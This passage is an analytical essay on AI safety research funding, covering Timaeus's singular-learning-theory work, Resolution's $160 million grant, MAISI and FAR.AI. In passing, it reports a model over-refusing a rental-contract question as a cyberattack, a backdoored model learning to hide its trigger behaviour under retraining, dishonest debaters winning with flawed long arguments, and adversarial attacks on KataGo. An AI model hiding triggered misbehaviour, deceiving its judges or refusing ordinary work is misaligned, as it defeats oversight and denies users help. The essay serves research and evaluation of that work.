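| 2,700 | 27.0 | 23.7 | 27 to 1 for the complex solution |
| 5,000 | 50.0 | 25.6 | 40 billion to 1 for the complex solution |

The formula leaves out smaller terms, so a real switch might come somewhat earlier or later. But the table shows why SLT treats learning as a series of phase transitions. The learner switches from one solution to the other within a few hundred data points, even though the data arrive steadily and neither solution changes.

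Researchers can rarely calculate λ exactly for a neural network. They estimate it near one particular solution, and call the result the local learning coefficient (LLC). Starting from the trained weights, a program takes a random walk that favours low loss and stays close to where it began. The estimate is

LLC ≈ (n / log n) × (average loss on the walk − loss at the start)

With 10,000 data points, n/log n is about 1,086. If the loss on the walk is 0.002 higher on average, the LLC is about 1,086 × 0.002, or 2.2. A high LLC means that small changes to the weights raise the loss a lot, so the network works well only if those weights are set precisely.

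### From the superposition model to small language models

Developers train a network by starting with one setting of the weights and adjusting it in small steps that reduce the loss, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Watanabe's theory instead describes learning that keeps probabilities for every setting, so it doesn't guarantee that sudden changes during SGD correspond to the switches in the table. The founders conjectured that most of these changes do, because the shape of the loss around each solution affects both.

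The superposition model was a good test case because it is simple enough to analyse by hand. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), Zhongtian Chen and colleagues derived an exact formula for its loss. They found that when the model has two hidden dimensions, regular polygons are critical points, where the loss has no slope and SGD therefore slows down. They then compared a Bayesian learner as data accumulate with SGD as training continues. Both moved from simple arrangements with a high loss to more complex ones with a lower loss, and the LLC detected the transitions.

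The formula implies that if SGD moves from one solution to another with a lower loss and a higher λ, a Bayesian learner would make the same switch at some amount of data. If the second solution had both a lower loss and a lower λ, the learner would prefer it from the start and never switch. So researchers can look for evidence of a Bayesian transition by comparing LLCs before and after a sudden change in SGD.

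Chen's paper supports the conjecture in one very small system. It is little evidence of what Timaeus could do with a grant, because the researchers had mostly or entirely finished it before the lab launched, as Timaeus (2024) acknowledged. Chen was a doctoral student in Melbourne, and Murfet was the only founder among the five authors.

The lab itself next studied transformers, the type of network that language models use. Hoogland and colleagues examined one with 3 million parameters that predicts text and one with 50,000 that learns linear regression. The LLC showed that both went through distinct stages. The language model's stages included learning which words follow which and, later, learning to continue a pattern that had appeared earlier in the text. Some of the boundaries between stages were not visible in the loss, and in certain stages the loss barely changed while the LLC fell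 substantially.

These results led Timaeus (2024) to revise the original idea. It reported that the transitions were consistent with SLT but not necessarily fast, and started calling them "developmental stages" instead. The falling LLC is also puzzling, because under the formula above a Bayesian learner would have preferred the simpler solution all along. SGD may just have been slow to find it.

In a later study of the 3-million-parameter model, George Wang and colleagues measured the LLC for individual attention heads or for particular kinds of text. This let them track how the heads developed different functions. They found that some induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, partly specialised in computer code.

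The experiment closest to the worked example is by Liam Carroll and colleagues. They gave a transformer examples of a hidden linear rule and had it predict the next value. The rules used in training came from a fixed list. A network can solve this task with ridge regression, a standard method that works for any rule, or it can memorise the list and work out which entry fits. Memorising gives a lower error on the training rules but becomes more complex as the list gets longer. The networks memorised short lists and kept to the general method for long ones. With lists of medium length, they learned the general method first and later switched to memorising, as the trade-off between loss and complexity predicts. This matters for safety because a model that has learned a good general rule may lose it with more training.

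Hoogland called the six-month project a major success when he closed it in 2024. The team had kept its main promises but still had to classify the weights involved in each transition, which it had also promised to do.

### Larger models

By early 2024 the team had checked its estimates in deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters. These networks have no ReLU or similar function, and mathematicians can work out the right answer for them. A year later Timaeus (2025) reported that the method also worked on language models with billions of parameters. A few hundred samples from a handful of random walks often gave consistent results, although the researchers had worried that larger models would need impossibly many steps. They also borrowed a technique from ordinary training to adjust the step size automatically.

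Consistent estimates can still be inaccurate. Nobody knows the true learning coefficient of a large language model, so the only check is whether the estimates predict something else. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), which the UK AI Security Institute funded, tested them against compression. The researchers compressed models from Pythia, a family of open language models, by storing their weights less precisely and by other methods. The estimated LLC was closely related to how far they could compress a model before it got worse. This has a practical use, because a thief has to move all of a model's weights, so a model that compresses well is easier to steal.

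The lab's newer tools measure what it calls susceptibilities, or how parts of a model respond to small changes in the training data. The lab hopes to choose the data so that a network develops the structure its developers want. *Developmental Interpretability*, the research community's website, lists several January 2026 papers on these themes, including *Patterning*, by Wang and Murfet, and one that applies the theory to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Much of the work still uses small models. The 1,943 models that Timaeus has published on Hugging Face include many small networks, some with about 5 million parameters, as well as versions of a Pythia model with a billion.

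### Objections to SLT as a route to safety

When Timaeus launched, it acknowledged what it considered the strongest criticism, that nobody knew how common phase transitions were or whether they were a good target for alignment research. One reader doubted that anyone had found them outside toy models. A network's loss often falls slowly, then fast, then slowly again, but learning several connected parts at once can produce the same curve without a phase transition in the physicists' sense. One of the researchers agreed that nobody had established Bayesian transitions in larger networks, but thought it reasonable to be confident that they existed.

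The discovery that stages can be slow limits one argument for the programme. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, had pointed out that people can see where a network is heading when it changes gradually, so they most need to detect sudden changes. That argument doesn't apply to slow stages. The LLC may still be worth measuring in such cases because it can reveal changes that don't show up in the loss, but it would then be useful for finding hidden structure rather than for warning of a jump.

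Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of alignment, reviewed the programme more than a year after its launch and found it one of the most interesting in the field. She thought two pieces were missing. The first was a proper connection to SGD, because SLT describes ideal Bayesian learning, which no computer can carry out for a large network. The second was an explanation of what is special about transformers, because SLT applies to all sorts of models. She wrote that if someone found these pieces, SLT would simply be the theory of deep learning. Timaeus can answer the first point with experiments in which trained networks behave as the theory suggests, but researchers have worked out the connection in detail only for the superposition model. Kosoy would also have given less prominence to phase transitions and more to how networks generalise, meaning how they behave on inputs unlike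 those in their training.

Adam Gleave, who leads the nonprofit lab FAR.AI, had a more general doubt, because he had seen other elegant approximations turn out not to explain much. One was the neural tangent kernel, which treats a very wide network as a much simpler kind of model. He therefore wanted more evidence than usual before he believed in SLT, and said he didn't understand it well enough to judge. He expected the team to notice if it reached a dead end and to move on.

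Even a perfect estimate of λ would not show whether a model is safe, because the formula favours simple solutions with a low loss, and a harmful solution can be simple. Timaeus took up an example from Hubinger and colleagues, who had trained a language model to misbehave when it saw a certain trigger. When they tried to remove the habit by training the model on cases where it misbehaved, it learned to respond to a narrower trigger instead. They suspected that SGD favours the simpler modification, which in this case was to hide the behaviour rather than remove it. SLT might eventually explain when that happens, and Timaeus hopes to use the explanation to choose better training data. In early 2025 the lab acknowledged that validating the science did not establish whether the research would make a difference to safety.

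The founders had also listed ways their plan could fail. Important structures might form too gradually to notice, or transitions might happen too often for anyone to sort through. A single transition might involve most of the network. Researchers might also understand many transitions separately without being able to fit them together, a problem similar to the one the Alignment Research Center later had with its 432-parameter network. Success also carries a risk, because a better theory of learning could help companies build more powerful models. The founders considered this risk low for the first year, were less confident about later years, and declined to say publicly how it might happen.

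### The request for $670,000

In 2024 Timaeus asked Manifund's donors for $670,000 to apply its tools to AI safety. Its *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp* gives an eight-month budget.

| Item | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and research assistants (3.4 full-time posts) | $355,000 | 53% |
| Core team and support staff (1.8 full-time posts) | $145,000 | 22% |
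| Fiscal sponsorship and buffer | $85,000 | 13% |
| Computing | $55,000 | 8% |
| Travel and retreats | $30,000 | 4% |
| Total | $670,000 | 100% |

The lab had enough money to run for about six more months and wanted to extend that to a year. Computing was a small part of the cost, although the team planned to work on models with billions of parameters.

Donors gave $80,680, or 12 per cent of what the lab had asked for, almost all of it in two payments of $50,000 and $30,000. At the planned rate of spending, this would have funded the whole programme for less than a month, or the core team and support staff alone for about four and a half months. Hoogland thanked Gleave and Manifund's Austin Chen. Gleave had disclosed that he advised Timaeus about once a month and that Hoogland worked in an office that FAR.AI runs, so FAR.AI might earn a little more rent if Timaeus grew. Chen approved the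 grant and said Manifund accepts such conflicts if people declare them.

Hoogland closed the project with a final report in August 2026, more than a year after the funded work stopped. The lab had proposed four projects and finished none of them as described.

It began with an evaluation meant to examine how a model reaches its answers as well as how many it gets right. Working with the UK AI Security Institute, the team tried to use the LLC to distinguish a model that had memorised a test from one that had learned the subject. The team expected to finish by March 2025 but never published the result. Other researchers had meanwhile arrived at some of the main ideas, which made the project less valuable, and part of the remaining work went into the paper on compression.

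The second project was a detector for backdoors, hidden triggers like the one Hubinger's team had planted. Timaeus didn't build it, but someone else succeeded at a similar project with a closely related tool. The third, on why training favours simple solutions that may be deceptive, led to a position paper and continuing work on the biases of reward models, which score another model's answers during training. Hoogland's team dropped the fourth, on how a very long prompt full of bad examples can lead a model to break its rules, and studied related questions instead.

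The lab had asked for the $80,680 as project money, but in practice it was general support. The donors had covered only an eighth of the budget, and Hoogland said openly that the shortfall and changing priorities had both affected the work. The donors therefore had less reason to complain than a foundation that had paid for four specified projects.

### Who paid the core team

At first the core team had only the Manifund grant to live on. Later in the autumn of 2023, SFF gave $455,000, more than three times the Manifund grant, according to Manifund (2026). Between October 2023 and the middle of 2024, the lab raised $800,000 from Manifund, SFF, the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. That was enough to last until 1 January 2025, or about $53,000 a month over 15 months.

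| Date | Team | Money | Runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 4 | About $145,000 | Six months, as planned |
| February 2024 | 6 | Added SFF's $455,000 | About eight months |
| Mid-2024 | 6.5 full-time posts | $800,000 raised since October 2023 | About six months |
| Early 2025 | 8, soon up to 12 | About $2.5 million for 2025 | To the end of the year |

The larger grants came in 2025, when Coefficient Giving made two, of $2 million and $1.5 million, according to Manifund. Hoogland says money from Coefficient Giving, SFF and the UK AI Security Institute kept the lab going when its second Manifund request fell short. He doesn't say how much each funder contributed to the core team's salaries, but Manifund's $80,680 can have paid only a small part of them.

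Timaeus started with low pay. In February 2024 it said its salaries were well below the standard in AI safety, and that it would lose excellent researchers if this continued. That year research assistants started at $35 an hour as contractors, without benefits. The budget for the second request implies that a full-time post in the core or support staff cost about $121,000 a year, presumably including taxes and benefits. In early 2025 Timaeus advertised salaries of $70,000 to $140,000 for roles ranging from junior engineer to research lead with a doctorate. Even the top of that range was below the $150,000 that critics had given two years earlier as the starting salary for junior and mid-level engineers at Redwood. A year after that advertisement, Timaeus offered contractors $50 to $100 an hour, based on salaries of $80,000 to $160,000.

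### What the early money changed

Manifund uses Timaeus as its main argument for regranting. It treats the lab as a start-up and the donors as its investors. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, and Resolution received a $160 million grant in 2026. Manifund credits Timaeus with 20 per cent of that grant, or $32 million, which is 53 times what Timaeus raised in 2023. On this basis, the regrantors' $143,000 would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund's regrantors had given away in total.

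The result depends heavily on the 20 per cent figure, which is a guess. Manifund considers it conservative, since about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus. If it were below about 14 per cent, this grant alone would no longer repay the whole programme. At 5 per cent, the $143,000 would have grown to $1.9 million.

A more serious problem is that the calculation treats a grant as a return. When investors buy into a start-up at a high price, the earlier investors own shares they can sell, but donors have nothing to sell. Resolution has yet to spend its $160 million, and the size of the grant reflects what Coefficient Giving hopes for, not what anyone has achieved. If the research fails, a bigger grant will mean more money lost. Manifund also chose this example after seeing which of its grants had done best, and Manifund (2026) repeats the calculation in an appeal for more donations.

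Hoogland makes the smaller claim that the grant was the team's first money for research and let it start "months earlier" than it otherwise would have. Richardson, in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, also written for Manifund, puts the gain at months too, and says his views are tentative. Neither says that Timaeus would not have existed without the grant.

Timaeus would probably have gone ahead without the regrants. The founders had already held a conference attended by about 40 people in person and 140 online, published their plan and applied to SFF, which gave them three times as much as the regrants a few months later. Murfet had a university salary, and the paper on the superposition model was nearly complete. But without the regrants, the other three might have spent the autumn looking for money or doing other work, and the team could not have hired research assistants until SFF paid.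 The study of small transformers, which the lab had ready to report in February 2024, would very likely have come out later.

However, SFF's grant may have depended on the regrants. Manifund (2025) thinks public comments by Hubinger and Kidd likely helped Timaeus raise that money. This is plausible, because SFF's recommenders work in a hurry and few of them probably knew the mathematics. Manifund also complains that donors to nonprofits often wait for one another, each hoping to save its own money, and a public grant from a respected researcher can end the wait. If SFF had refused or given much less, the founders might well have taken other jobs before a larger funder noticed them.

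Hubinger's role is the best argument for regranting in this case. He had supervised Hoogland, so he could judge him without a three-month investigation. But he was also listed as an adviser to Timaeus when it launched, and the closeness that let him act early made him less impartial. That seems acceptable for a first grant of $100,000, because the loss would have been small if he had been wrong, and other donors could read his reasons and disagree.

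Manifund argues that starting a safety project even three months earlier is very valuable, because the leading AI company may be only three months ahead of its rivals when it automates its own research. But Timaeus's later growth depended on when SFF and Open Philanthropy made their decisions, and on people at the UK AI Security Institute who were ready to start a lab with it. Starting three months later in 2023 might therefore have delayed its later work by three months, or not at all.

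This kind of money can quickly become less important to a lab. When Timaeus made its second request, in 2024, it received $589,000 less from Manifund's donors than it wanted. It dropped or changed its projects, but within months it had about $2.5 million for the following year.

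## Resolution: a 160 million dollar grant for alignment theory

In June 2026, four people from Timaeus and three from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team started a nonprofit research organisation called Sequent. Two weeks later they renamed it Resolution because, according to its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, a friend and former colleague had just launched a company called Sequent. Irving had also been chief scientist at the UK institute. Before that, at OpenAI and DeepMind, he helped develop the standard method of using people's ratings of a model's answers to train it. Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau also came from the institute, where their team had run the Alignment Project, the government programme that supported ARC's work on random networks. Holness-Tofts had earlier co-written the original introductory course on effective altruism, according to MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts*.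 The four from Timaeus were Hoogland, van Wingerden, Marco Cozzi and Murfet, who had by then given up his tenured university post.

### The grant

At its launch, Resolution hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million. In July it announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, 64 times what Timaeus had for all of 2025. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", as Pirate Wires (2026) reported.

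According to Resolution, $108 million of the grant is a base, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the lab needs. This split protects Coefficient Giving if Resolution can't find enough good people. It also gives Resolution a reason to hire quickly, which could tempt it to lower its hiring standards.

Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation, although its investigations of complex grants normally take at least four months. Its staff presumably had less to find out because it already funded Timaeus and Irving had a long public record. Still, it had examined MIRI far more thoroughly in 2016 before giving it $500,000.

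Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder to start with. Resolution plans to raise larger sums from several sources once it can show that AI systems speed up its research. Until then it depends on one donor even more than Redwood did, and small donors could not replace that funding. If Resolution spent the base evenly over three years, the $1.8 million that about 350 people gave to MIRI's 2025 appeal would pay for less than three weeks of its work.

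### Staff, computing and regrants

The founders planned to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. They may now be moving faster, since a job listing on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* mentions more than 60 staff in six months, although an AI system wrote its text. Resolution's announcement gives no end date for the grant, so the table is based on the assumption that the lab spends the whole base, and nothing else, evenly over two or three years.

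| Average number of staff | Base per person per year, over two years | Base per person per year, over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | $1,350,000 | $900,000 |
| 60 | $900,000 | $600,000 |
| 80 | $675,000 | $450,000 |

For comparison, Timaeus's 2024 request to Manifund works out at about $193,000 per full-time post per year. With 60 people over three years, Resolution would have three times as much per person. The team will be smaller at first, so the money could last longer.

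Much of the grant will go on pay. Resolution's *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*, a job advertisement from September 2026, lists five salary levels from $236,000 to $930,000. Most strong researchers would start at $236,000 or $346,000. Timaeus offered $70,000 to $140,000 in early 2025. If the 60 people earn $350,000 on average, and taxes and benefits add 20 per cent, they would cost $25.2 million of the $36 million a year, leaving $10.8 million for offices, security, computing and everything else. Resolution says it pays well above nonprofit and academic norms, but it does not try to match the shares that AI companies give their staff.

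The computing budget covers commercial AI models to help with research, and processors for small and medium experiments. Resolution plans no large training runs, but it expects to need good security because AI companies may keep their best models from the public for long periods and share them only with organisations that can protect them. One large lab can spread the cost of security over many projects. If automated research goes well, the founders want to be ready to raise at least ten times their original target, which would be more than $1 billion.

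A small part of the base is for regrants to outside researchers and to services shared by the whole field. The founders had worried that a large organisation would raise money more easily than small ones, and saw regranting as one way to offset this. Resolution's researchers can judge work that a foundation officer would struggle to assess, much as Hubinger could judge Hoogland. But small labs that accept the money will depend on an organisation that also competes with them for staff.

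### Directors with their own areas

Resolution has a handful of research directors, who report to Irving. Each has substantial control over the research, hiring and culture of one area. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity close to effective altruism, Irving listed the initial areas as learning theory, scalable oversight, complexity theory, personas, agent foundations and philosophy. Learning theory includes the singular learning theory that Timaeus worked on. Scalable oversight means using AI systems to help people supervise systems more capable than themselves. Research on personas is about why a model's traits tend to go together. For example, researchers have found that training a model to write insecure code can also make it praise dictators.

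The founders want these groups in one organisation because each may solve another's problem. For example, a supervision method may be safe in theory only if training reaches a particular stable outcome, and learning theory could help show whether training will reach it. Separate organisations that exchanged ideas every six months would do so only four to six times in the two to three years that Irving thinks may be left before superintelligence.

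One team will continue Agent Foundations research in the spirit of the programme that MIRI scaled back, on subjects such as what concepts are and how agents come to trust each other. Its members are Jeremy Gillen, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Kaarel Hänni and Scott Garrabrant, first author on "Logical Induction". Coefficient Giving's advisers doubted the value of MIRI's programme in 2016, but the funder presumably knew that some of its money might go to such research, because Resolution's launch plans mentioned agent foundations. It left the choice of people to Resolution.

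In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen writes that his team's work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and that delaying or stopping the race towards it is generally more important than technical research. He isn't sure how much AI will speed up the team's work. He had also worried that Resolution's efforts to automate research might make AI systems more capable, though his best guess is that it will avoid work that does this. Resolution lets its staff publish these doubts under its name, so it at least doesn't require them to agree with it.

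### Why the founders want proofs

AI companies mostly study alignment by experiment. They train a model, look for bad behaviour and correct it. The founders of Resolution object that this gives no principled way to know when a method will stop working, and they expect trouble when models become more capable than the people supervising them. Irving's example is Sparrow, a DeepMind model that had learned to avoid racist answers to factual questions. After his team also trained it on poetry, it readily produced racist poems. The interviewer, Tom Reed, suggested that more capable models would carry good behaviour over to new situations. Irving thought that might be partly true, but a leading model had recently refused to help with a question about his rental contract, treating it as a cyberattack.

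Resolution hopes to find what it calls asymptotic guarantees. These are proofs that a training method brings the chance of unsafe behaviour down to a tolerable level once quantities such as training time or the amount of data are large enough. If p(n) is that chance after training on n examples, and δ is the risk you are willing to accept, the proof has to show that there is some number N such that

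p(n) ≤ δ whenever n ≥ N

As an invented example, suppose a theorem shows that p(n) is at most c/√n for some constant c. To get the risk down to one in a thousand, you need 1,000,000 × c² examples, which is a million if c is 1 and a trillion if c is 1,000. A proof may show that c exists without giving its value. "Logical Induction" has a similar weakness.

Mathematicians have proved guarantees like this for some kinds of reinforcement learning, but not for neural networks. Resolution aims to prove them under simplifying assumptions about training, rather than for neural networks, and then to bring real training as close to those assumptions as it can.

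One method it might analyse this way is debate, in which two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person judges who is right. Honesty is meant to be the winning strategy, because an honest debater can point out the other's mistake. Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, tested this at OpenAI with human debaters and physics problems. Dishonest debaters found that they could win with a long, complicated argument whose flaw neither side could locate. If one step in 100 is wrong and the honest debater doesn't know which, a step picked at random has only a 1 in 100 chance of being the wrong one. Irving says nobody has a good solution.

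Current models would not reveal this problem well because their debates break down after a few exchanges. A theorist can write down what much stronger debaters would do, which is a fair argument for theory. However, Barnes found the problem by experiment before anyone described it mathematically, so the case also shows how much theorists can miss.

### Theory as a filter for automated research

The founders expect to use AI systems for much of the research, and Irving thinks theory may be easier to automate than experiments. A proof is either valid or not, so developers can train and test models on finding proofs more easily than on choosing promising experiments. Shortly before the lab launched, AI models disproved a well-known geometric conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

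They also want theory to catch mistakes in what the AI systems produce. In an invented example, AI agents produce 1,000 claims, of which 100 are true, and experiments pass all the true claims and a fifth of the false ones, leaving 100 true and 180 false. If theorists then rule out nine in ten of the false claims, 18 remain, and 85 per cent of the surviving claims are true. But if theorists and experimenters share a wrong assumption, the theorists may rule out only half of the false claims. Then 90 remain, and 53 per cent of the surviving claims are true. A second check therefore helps much less if it fails in the same cases as the first.

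Even a valid proof shows only that a conclusion follows from certain definitions, and someone still has to judge whether those definitions describe a real AI system. The founders call their own theories and proofs "toy", say that even a formal proof would need experimental support, and suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. They also think today's models have much less of this judgment than the best researchers. So automation would help most with proving things, and the harder job of deciding what to prove would still depend on a few people.

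The founders refer readers to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis and colleagues, 2026) for a detailed discussion of such worries. When research depends on judgment, some of an AI system's mistakes will be very hard to catch, even if the system is not trying to deceive anyone. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) is more encouraging, reporting that automated researchers made progress on ten known kinds of failure. But benchmarks or automated audits could measure success on all ten. The paper cites Bowkis and colleagues in warning that its results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, which includes much of Resolution's theory.

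Resolution's founders say they are not confident that automation will work in time, and they plan to study how it could fail while they try to make it work. The philosophy team is considering research on which conceptual work, if any, people should delegate to AI models. If the answer is very little, Resolution could still employ a large group of theorists, but by the founders' own estimates, the theorists might not have time to finish without help from AI.

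### Independence and the shortage of researchers

The founders could have joined an AI company, which would have given them access to its models, its security and knowledge of how it trains them. They stayed outside partly so they could speak up if they found alignment was harder than people hoped. Irving already says publicly that the right time to slow AI development is now. The founders also think that safety research inside the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, nearly all experimental, and that even a theory team there would feel pressure to work on more urgent problems. Irving understands why the companies prefer experiments, which have worked well for years, and admits that they might be right.

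Their independence has limits. Like METR, Resolution will need companies to keep giving it access to their best models, even after an unwelcome result. Resolution also hopes that the OpenAI Foundation and people who own Anthropic shares will make new donations to AI safety groups. If it accepts such money, its funding will depend partly on the success of companies it may have to criticise.

Experienced researchers may be harder to find than money. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving was offering new AI safety groups up to $20 million each, and more in exceptional cases, according to Astral Codex Ten. Resolution's founders acknowledge that the field has too few experienced people to start such groups, and that their own hiring could worsen the shortage. Resolution can easily pay researchers more than a lab like the early Timaeus could.

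It may also do little for younger researchers. At the launch, the founders did not plan to hire people who still needed much mentoring, and they admitted that this could leave such people with fewer opportunities. They thought this would be a real loss, because a field needs new people for new ideas, especially if machines can do more of the routine work. The policy makes most sense if superintelligence is two or three years away, as Irving expects. If it takes ten or twenty years, as he hopes, it might have been wiser to spend more of the money on training people. The policy already seems to be softening, since Gillen's team plans to take on interns and junior researchers later.

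### The Mathematical AI Safety Institute

Another new organisation, the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI), is looking for theorists outside the field. Its co-founder Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in July 2026. He first planned to work on safety at OpenAI, but announced MAISI in September. The other co-founder is Andrew Critch of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, another co-author of "Logical Induction".

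Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, reports that MAISI will bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to work with the engineers and researchers who build advanced models. The institute wants to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027 and 30 to 100 for September 2027. Coefficient Giving supplied the first $10 million. In *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*, a German newspaper interview with Tsimerman, Jackson reports that MAISI is still looking for other funders. It will need them if it grows as planned, because $10 million is about $333,000 each for 30 people, which should be plenty for one semester, but only $100,000 each for 100.

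MAISI's approach has some advantages over Resolution's. Visiting professors can presumably return to their universities, so they risk less by trying a new subject, and each one who stays is an additional safety researcher, not one who moved from another safety lab. But one semester is very short for someone who has to learn how AI systems work before they can find a useful problem. Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* reports that MAISI will also bypass academic peer review so that it can publish quickly. Other mathematicians can still check its proofs afterwards, but newcomers to AI safety may need more help choosing definitions that fit real systems, and reviewers from the field could have provided some of that help.

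## FAR.AI, EleutherAI and the Allen Institute: other mixes of funders

Resolution began with one funder, while FAR.AI, EleutherAI and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) each have several. A lab with several funders can still be unable to survive the loss of one. FAR.AI is a Berkeley lab that looks for weaknesses in AI systems. EleutherAI grew out of a group of volunteers who built open language models. Ai2 is a Seattle institute that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started in 2014. Allen was not an EA donor, so Ai2 is a rough comparison for the labs that EA money supports.

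| | FAR.AI | EleutherAI | Ai2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main donors | Coefficient Giving and four smaller funders | Technology companies, individuals and Open Philanthropy | Allen's estate, then a foundation he planned; recently also Nvidia and the US government |
| Share from the largest donor | Probably more than 80% of the money promised in 2025 | Unclear | Probably most of its income up to 2024 |
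| What pays core staff | A three-year grant for the research team | Open Philanthropy for the interpretability group; unclear for the rest | Yearly general funding, which is now ending |
| Research | Attacks on real AI systems, and defences against them | Open language models and interpretability | Open models, and AI for science and the environment |

### Five funders, one of them very large

FAR.AI was a project of a fiscal sponsor, the Players Philanthropy Fund, for most of 2022 and became an independent charity that October, according to its page *We are committed to transparency*. Siviq, which collects charities' tax data, reports that FAR.AI spent $8.6 million in 2024, three times as much as in 2023. FAR.AI ended 2024 with net assets of $22.5 million, equal to about 31 months of spending at that year's rate.

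In January 2026, FAR.AI announced that it had obtained more than $30 million in commitments during 2025 (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). It named Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences among its five main supporters. The AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum (an association of AI companies) supports, also contributed, as did CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University.

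Most of the money for FAR.AI came from Coefficient Giving. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* (2026) lists a grant of $28,675,000 over three years, dated September 2025, when Coefficient Giving was still called Open Philanthropy. The site took the entry from the funder's own list of grants. An automatic check in April 2026 found the same recipient, amount and date in a copy of that list, so the figure is very likely right.

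If "over $30 million" means between $30 million and $35 million, this one grant made up 82 to 96 per cent of the total. The other four funders would then have promised a combined $1.3 million to $6.3 million, enough to run the lab for two to nine months at its 2024 rate of spending.

Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)* lists another $6.65 million from Coefficient Giving over two years, apparently from April 2025, for events and outreach. The two grants add up to $35.3 million, well above the announced minimum even without the other funders' money. Perhaps FAR.AI left the events grant out of its total or chose a cautious round number. If both grants count, the other funders would need to have promised almost $9 million for Coefficient Giving's share to fall below 80 per cent.

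Some of the other four funders also have ties that make the group less diverse than it looks. CSET started in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, and the AI Safety Fund's money comes partly from companies whose models FAR.AI might test. So "multi-funder" mostly means that five organisations reviewed and approved of the lab's work. This is useful because a donor who already knows a lab can act faster in an emergency, but the smaller funders could hardly keep a lab of this size going if Coefficient Giving left.

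It is harder to tell who funded FAR.AI in 2024, when it took in $24.3 million. Open Philanthropy's known grants for the year come to about $5.3 million, including $1.1 million of general support apparently given in January. Someone else may have given most of the rest. Grantable's *Far Ai Inc* lists $14.4 million from the National Philanthropic Trust under 2025, 94 per cent of the grants it records for that year. The trust manages accounts for donors who recommend where their money should go, so its name doesn't show who gave the money. It could have come from a donor with no link to Coefficient Giving, or from the same donor by another route.

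### From small project grants to a salary budget

Open Philanthropy's early grants to FAR.AI were small, and many were for specific work. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — General Support (2022)* records $625,000 that the lab could spend as it liked. In 2023, Open Philanthropy gave $100,000 to develop a type of neural network that would be easier to interpret. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Interpretability Research* says Alex Tamkin led that project on an Open Philanthropy fellowship. Open Philanthropy lists a separate $50,000 for interpretability research with Tamkin.

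In 2024 FAR.AI received $680,000 for research expenses on several projects by independent researchers mentored by Ethan Perez, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Alignment Research Projects (July 2024)*. Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Field Building* lists a further $1.8 million over two years for events and $1.7 million over three years for FAR Labs, the shared office where Timaeus's director worked. These grants helped FAR.AI support other people's work but did little for its own permanent researchers.

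The grant of September 2025 is different because it pays for the team itself. According to Longterm Wiki, it is for expanding the technical research team, including internships and fellowships, along with a governance team and related costs. It averages $9.6 million a year, more than the whole lab spent in 2024. FAR.AI plans to go from 15 researchers to more than 30. The imaginary six-researcher lab spent $260,000 per researcher each year, overheads included, and at that rate 30 would cost $7.8 million. In theory, one donor could be paying for nearly every researcher FAR.AI has. It is still a kind of project grant, but the project is so broad that the difference from general support may not matter much until 2028.

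In return, FAR.AI aims to train more than 20 fellows a year, hold three Alignment Workshops annually instead of two, and achieve three to five "major technical breakthroughs" by 2028. A funder can count fellows and workshops, but it is much harder to predict how many breakthroughs a research team will have, or to agree afterwards on what counts as one.

FAR.AI also earns some money from consulting for organisations that build or shape the most advanced models. It charges them so that its donors don't subsidise private companies, and gives discounts to nonprofits and public bodies. METR has chosen not to take payment from AI companies, so its donors pay for work that helps rich companies. FAR.AI, however, may need to criticise its paying clients' products. It says it has strict safeguards for its independence, and consulting fees are probably a small part of its income.

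### Beating a Go program that no human can beat

On the page *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit*, FAR.AI says it seeks quick experimental feedback on real problems, then works to get solutions adopted. Its best-known result concerns KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go better than any human.

Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The attacker played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned from what worked. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength, although human amateurs could beat it.

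The attacker got KataGo to surround a small group of the attacker's stones, so that KataGo's stones formed a ring. The attacker then slowly enclosed the ring from the outside. KataGo apparently evaluated the ring as safe when it wasn't, and didn't respond until it was too late to save the stones. The method was simple enough for a strong human player to learn and use without a computer's help.

A follow-up paper from 2024, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tested three defences: training KataGo on this kind of position, repeating the cycle of attack and retraining several times, and building the program on a different type of network. The defences helped against the old attacks, but newly trained attackers still won between 78 and 91 per cent of games, mostly with variations on the same ring.

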